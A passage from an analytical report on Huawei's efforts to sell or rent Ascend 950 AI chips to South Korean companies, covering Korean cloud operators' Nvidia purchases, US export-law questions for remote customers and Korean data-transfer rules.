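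LG Uplus knows Huawei better than any other Korean operator does, having used its network equipment since about 2013. That experience might make it less nervous about Huawei's engineering, but buying more from Huawei now would invite further questions about security. LG Uplus now presents itself as an AI software company and stresses safety and security, according to IEEE ComSoc's *South Korea’s top 3 telcos reinvent themselves*. In October 2026, members of parliament questioned the government about an alleged cover-up of hacking at the company.

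**Kakao, Naver and NHN Cloud** get Nvidia GPUs through the government purchase and in return set some or most of them aside for public use. The government uses 2,040 of Kakao's 2,424 GPUs and 2,296 of Naver's 3,056, which leaves 384 for Kakao and 760 for Naver. Those are small numbers for a commercial cloud, so the purchase alone does not meet the operators' own demand. But their staff are building and running Nvidia systems at public expense, which makes Nvidia the easier choice when they expand.

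Samsung SDS leads the consortium for the National AI Computing Centre, one of the planned sites for the government's 50,000 GPUs. Its sister company Samsung Electronics plans a data centre with over 50,000 more. Either project would make Samsung a large Nvidia customer.

### Purchases of Korean accelerators

Some Korean companies have been willing to try chips from smaller suppliers. Oh reports in *KT Cloud Builds Massive AI Training GPU Infrastructure* that in 2022 KT Cloud was building a large GPU cluster for training while developing a Korean AI chip with Rebellions. In July 2025 the Korean designer FuriosaAI announced that LG AI Research, which develops LG's language models, had adopted its RNGD accelerator after seven months of tests. It is unclear how many Korean chips the cloud operators have bought since.

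LG's seven-month evaluation gives an idea of how long a careful buyer takes. If a Korean company had started a similar evaluation of Ascend in July 2026, when ETNews reported the sales plan, it would not finish until early 2027. Huawei's software is more mature than a start-up's, which could shorten the work, but the legal review would probably take longer.

### Why has no buyer come forward?

Late supply and fear of US law probably explain most of the buyers' silence, and weak demand for Ascend in particular may also contribute. Secret purchases are possible, but there is little reason to think anyone has made a large one.

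The fourth quarter began on 1 October, so Huawei had less than ten weeks to turn its planned launch into a public sale before the searches ended. A Korean SuperPod built from the 950DT could hardly have been running much before mid-November, when the first Chinese cluster to use that chip reportedly began operating. This timing does not explain the absence of the older 950PR, which Huawei could have supplied on single cards.

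Huawei struggled to get Ascend chips to potential customers for much of 2025, according to a Bloomberg report cited by IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025). At the time, it planned to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, enough for 800,000 chips with two dies each. Epoch AI's more recent estimate of 1.5 million chips is nearly twice as high, so a general shortage is a weaker explanation now than it would have been a year ago. Huawei could still be prioritizing Chinese customers.

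Fear of US law fits the behaviour of the largest companies, but none of them has given it as a reason. Even if it were the deciding factor, they would have good cause not to say so, because publicly blaming the US guidance could get them into legal trouble in China. Reputation is a further deterrent. A controversy broke out in October 2026 after about 16% of the Korean army's video-conferencing equipment was found to come from a Chinese manufacturer (Kim (2026), in *‘China phobia’ spreads from Huawei to the military*). A bank or telecoms company could expect similar criticism in the press if it processed customers' data on a Huawei machine.

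권 reported that Korean companies were still competing for scarce chips in July 2026, nine months after Nvidia's promise, so a general lack of demand for accelerators can be ruled out. The large Nvidia plans also leave room for an operator to try a 1,024-chip SuperPod if it wants to. If each of the seven operators bought one, their combined inference capacity would equal about 2,300 B300s on Cunningham's estimates, which is less than 1% of the number of GPUs Nvidia promised. It is unclear whether Ascend is cheap enough to justify the extra work, and nobody outside the negotiations can tell without a Korean price.

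A confidential purchase would be easy to miss. The chips in a 1,024-chip SuperPod would cost about $20.5 million, or 0.25% of Naver's 2025 sales of $8.18 billion. A listed company that size would probably not have to announce the purchase to investors. Procurement records are the most promising place to look for a small public buyer, such as a university or hospital.

Jiang's talk to an audience of chief information officers is the best evidence against a large secret deal. Jiang named LG, Samsung and Kakao as users of other Huawei products. A Korean company using Ascend would have been the most persuasive example for that audience, but when one of them asked directly about the chips, Jiang answered with a single word. The customer may have insisted on secrecy, or Huawei may have wanted to protect it from American attention, but the simpler explanation is that Huawei did not yet have a customer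 it could name.

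## Renting Ascend computing from Huawei's cloud

Korean companies may also be able to use Ascend 950 chips without importing them. On 30 November 2026, Huawei Cloud opened its Ascend 950 cluster service to customers outside China, two months after the Chinese launch, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). A company that rents doesn't need a distributor or floor space, but it may still break US law and may have to send its data to China.

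### What Huawei rents out

Huawei sells computing in two forms. With the AI Cluster Service (AICS), customers rent the chips and run their own software on them. With Model as a Service (MaaS), they send prompts to a model that Huawei runs and pay by the token.

| | AI Cluster Service | Model as a Service |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model | The customer | Huawei |
| Location | Overseas sites not published in the launch reports | China, even for customers who sign up elsewhere |
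| Price | None found | For DeepSeek-V3.1 in 2025, $0.54 per million input tokens and $1.62 per million output tokens |
| Open to Korean companies? | Unclear | Apparently, for internal use |

An AICS cluster has 1,024 cards and matches the 1 exaflop in FP8 of the largest Atlas 950 SuperPod on Huawei's product page. Together, its chips can address 256 terabytes of memory, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). Huawei (2026) says the service can connect more than 100,000 cards and produce 5 million tokens per second on 1,000 of them. That is 5,000 per card, over three times what MiniMax claimed for its own model on the 950DT. Huawei does not say which model or prompt length it used, so a customer cannot predict costs from this figure.

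Reliability matters more for training than for answering questions, because one failed chip can stop a whole training run. Huawei says AICS can train steadily for more than 40 days and recover from a fault within 10 minutes (Gibson, 2026, *Huawei is building an open agentic cloud*). No independent test of either claim is known.

The MaaS prices come from Huawei Cloud's *ModelArts Studio (MaaS) Text Dialog Model*, a price list for its Hong Kong region. At those rates, a company that sent a billion tokens a month and received 200 million back would pay about $860. Huawei may have changed its prices since, and the list does not identify the chips that run the service.

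Without an AICS price, nobody can say whether renting a cluster is cheaper than buying one, but a company with a quotation can make a rough comparison. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000, a 950DT used around the clock for three years costs about $0.76 an hour, excluding servers, electricity and staff. A company that needs the chips for only a few weeks could pay several times that rate and still spend less than it would by buying them.

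### Where the chips are, and who can sign up

Huawei has cloud regions in Singapore, Thailand, Hong Kong, Indonesia and the Philippines, and a local cloud with partners in Malaysia (Huawei, 2026), but none in Korea. It is not clear which of these sites have Ascend 950s. In July 2026 Huawei presented AICS to customers in Thailand (AAP, *Huawei Cloud Launches Agentic Infrastructure and CodeArts Agent OBT in Thailand*), but it could serve those customers from China. In June 2026 it was still only considering Ascend deployments in Latin America (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*).

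A data centre in Shantou, on the coast of China's Guangdong province, was built for foreign customers. It uses the 950DT and cost about 1 billion yuan ($150 million). ServerNews, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports that a Chinese company, Guangdong Tianyima Information Industry, runs it next to a landing station for China Telecom's undersea cables. If each chip cost $20,000, the whole budget would have bought at most about 7,500. By comparison, DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia.

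The business model is "token export", in which foreign customers send data to servers in China, which process it and send back the answers. China Daily's *Tokens are China's next goldmine* (2026) presents this as a new kind of Chinese export. Distance is not a major obstacle for Korea, because a signal takes only about 20 milliseconds to travel through fibre from Seoul to Shantou and back, although real routes are longer.

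Korean companies appear to be eligible for MaaS. Huawei Cloud's *MaaS Service Agreement History Version* (2026), dated 25 May 2026, excludes sales in the European Union but not in Korea. Customers registered outside Hong Kong must be enterprises and may use the service only internally, for example to analyse company documents or help employees write code. A Korean start-up therefore could not build a public chatbot on it under the standard terms.

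The AICS launch announcement covers markets outside China but does not list them. Huawei Cloud does not seem to be seeking Korean customers. None of the eight announcements from July to October 2026 on its *Press Releases* page concerns Korea, and its website is available in Japanese but not Korean. A Korean company might still be able to sign up through an office in Singapore, but US law would apply to it there too.

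### Is a remote customer "using" the chip?

General Prohibition 10 forbids people to "use" a chip when they know that someone broke US export law in connection with it. BIS does not define the word in its May 2025 guidance, and no court is known to have decided whether a customer who sends work to a chip in another country is using it.

The ordinary meaning of "use" favours a broad reading. Someone who rents a car uses it without owning it, and General Prohibition 10 lists "use" separately from "buy". The prohibition also covers dealing in an item "in whole or in part", so renting only a small share of a cluster would not obviously avoid it.

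A customer could argue that it receives a service and never obtains the chip. BIS's earlier view was that providing computing power over a network is not an export, but this would help the customer little because General Prohibition 10 covers more than exports. The November 2026 rule does not settle the question, because it controls the supply of American chips to data centres, not customers' use of Chinese chips.

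The EAR define "use" as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing, but BIS wrote that definition to decide which technology needs a licence. It normally requires all six activities. If General Prohibition 10 also required all six, it would exempt almost everyone, including most companies that own the chips. If operation alone is enough, liability depends on who operates the chip.

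An AICS customer chooses Ascend hardware, loads its own programs and decides when they run, which is close to what an owner does. A MaaS customer, by contrast, only asks for an answer, and Huawei decides which chip produces it. BIS is unlikely to have intended receiving an answer to count as use. If it counted, anybody who asked DeepSeek's chatbot a question could be using a Huawei chip, since DeepSeek appears to run many of them.

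Customers' knowledge differs between the two services in the same way. Huawei advertises AICS as an Ascend 950 service, so its customers could hardly deny knowing what they had rented. MaaS customers may not know which chip handles their prompts, but if they suspected it was an Ascend, they could not safely avoid asking.

Hughes Hubbard's advice was addressed to data centres, which hold the hardware, so it does not settle how the rules apply to remote customers. Still, BIS officials read the neighbouring word "service" broadly, which is a reason for caution. It is safest to assume that renting an AICS cluster counts as "use". Whether MaaS does is less clear, and a company that depends on the United States should get a written opinion from BIS before assuming that it doesn't.

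### How renting differs from owning

A renter that decides to comply with US law can stop using the chips much more easily than an owner, who would still have to deal with the hardware. The renter can delete its files and close the account, though this does not undo a past violation. Renters should avoid paying far in advance, because Huawei Cloud's general customer agreement allows extra charges when a customer ends a prepaid service early.

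The maximum civil penalty would be $300,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation, whether a company spent $1,000 on a test or $100,000. BIS would have little reason to pursue a customer that spent only $1,000, and a rental leaves no customs record. Huawei's billing records and the customer's own accounts would still show the payment.

Renting also creates a legal risk that a company with its own Ascend hardware in Korea might avoid. BIS added many Huawei Cloud companies to the Entity List in August 2020, so supplying them with software or technology covered by the EAR requires a licence. Uploading a file to a server in China can be an export. If a Korean engineer copied an American design program onto a rented cluster, the engineer's company might break US law even if the Ascend chips were made without breaking any rules.

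Published open-source software is generally outside the EAR, so a customer could upload PyTorch or an open model with much less concern. The customer would need to check proprietary American programs and controlled technical data before uploading them. The EAR exempt some transfers that stay encrypted from sender to recipient, but not data that the sender intentionally stores in China.

### What Korean companies may send to China

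Korean law allows companies to use a Chinese cloud but restricts what data they can put there. Under the Personal Information Protection Act, a company needs a legal ground to send personal data abroad, such as each person's consent. It can also send the data to a foreign contractor without separate consent if the transfer is necessary for its contract with the person and it discloses the transfer. A company can also send data to a country that Korea has officially recognized as protecting it adequately, but Korea is not known to have recognized China.

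The Personal Information Protection Commission, which enforces the law, can order a company to stop a transfer. In February 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in Korea on the commission's recommendation. In April the commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without consent, and had passed their prompts to an affiliate of ByteDance.

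A Korean company that used Huawei's MaaS would be responsible for following these rules. Under the May 2026 terms, Huawei processes prompts and answers in China, promises to delete them as soon as it has produced the answer, and makes the customer responsible for cross-border compliance. Customers must anonymise personal data where they can, which is hard to do reliably with free text because a complaint or medical note can identify someone without naming them. Huawei also limits its liability to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, so a customer might recover only a few thousand dollars after a leak that cost millions.

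Banks and insurers face a stricter rule. Korea's financial supervisors have required them to use cloud systems located in Korea when handling personal credit information or identifiers such as resident registration numbers. Since 2024 the supervisors have granted individual exemptions for some uses of generative AI, but a bank would find it much harder to justify one for Huawei's servers in China. Public bodies are even more restricted, because the security certification for their cloud suppliers has required systems and data to stay in Korea.

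Chipmakers, battery manufacturers and other holders of "national core technology" need the trade minister's approval to export it if they developed it with state research money. Otherwise, they must notify the government beforehand. Separate export controls cover sending strategic technology electronically. Regardless of how Korean law treats remote access to computing power, a company that uploaded controlled designs would be sending the technology itself abroad. Samsung, for example, could not safely assume that a prompt containing a memory design falls outside these rules.

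Encryption helps more with security than with these legal limits. In June 2026 Huawei announced a system that lets customers hold their own encryption keys, and "confidential inference", which is meant to protect data while the chip processes it. A bank's records would still be on a server in China. Huawei Cloud's general agreement also permits disclosure in response to a lawful government request. Other cloud companies have similar clauses, but China's government would have direct power over these servers.

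### Which work could move?

| Work | Main obstacle | Could it move? |
|---|---|---|
| Translating or summarising public documents | US law, if MaaS counts as use | Yes, for a company with little American business |
| Training a model on open data | US law, since the customer controls the cluster | Technically yes, but legally risky |
| Writing internal software | Secrets or American technology in the code | Only for code that is not sensitive |
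| Customer service with names and account details | Personal-data rules and Huawei's internal-use condition | Mostly no |
| Banking, government records or chip design | Location rules or controls on technology | No, in most cases |

Training could be the most valuable of these jobs. A 1,024-chip cluster running for 40 days at 30% of its advertised FP8 speed would do about 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. The usual rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per parameter per token, so this would be enough to train a 30-billion-parameter model on nearly 6 trillion tokens. The training text would fill roughly 24 terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could upload in a little over two days.

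The work of answering prompts is easier to move, but it is also easier to buy elsewhere. The first models Huawei offered on MaaS in Singapore came from the open GLM, DeepSeek and Qwen families. A Korean company can run open models on Nvidia chips at a Korean cloud operator and keep its data in Korea. Huawei's price would have to be low enough to make up for the legal work and the loss of control.

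MaaS could therefore take the place of buying hardware for small companies whose data isn't sensitive, though most of them would never have bought a SuperPod. It also lets Huawei earn money from Korea without stocking spare parts there or finding a distributor willing to take the legal risk.

AICS is more likely to help Huawei make a sale later. A customer could adapt its software to CANN, measure the speed of a full cluster and then move the same code to machines in Korea. This would give the customer a large-scale test, which Huawei cannot yet offer at any known site in Korea. BIS's exception for testing individual chips would probably not protect the customer.

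Korean companies that cannot send their real data to China, such as banks and manufacturers, have the strongest reason to buy after such a trial. They could test on public data and then install the hardware in Korea. But many of them also have valuable American business, so buying the hardware would solve the data problem but expose them to the greater legal risk of owning the chips.
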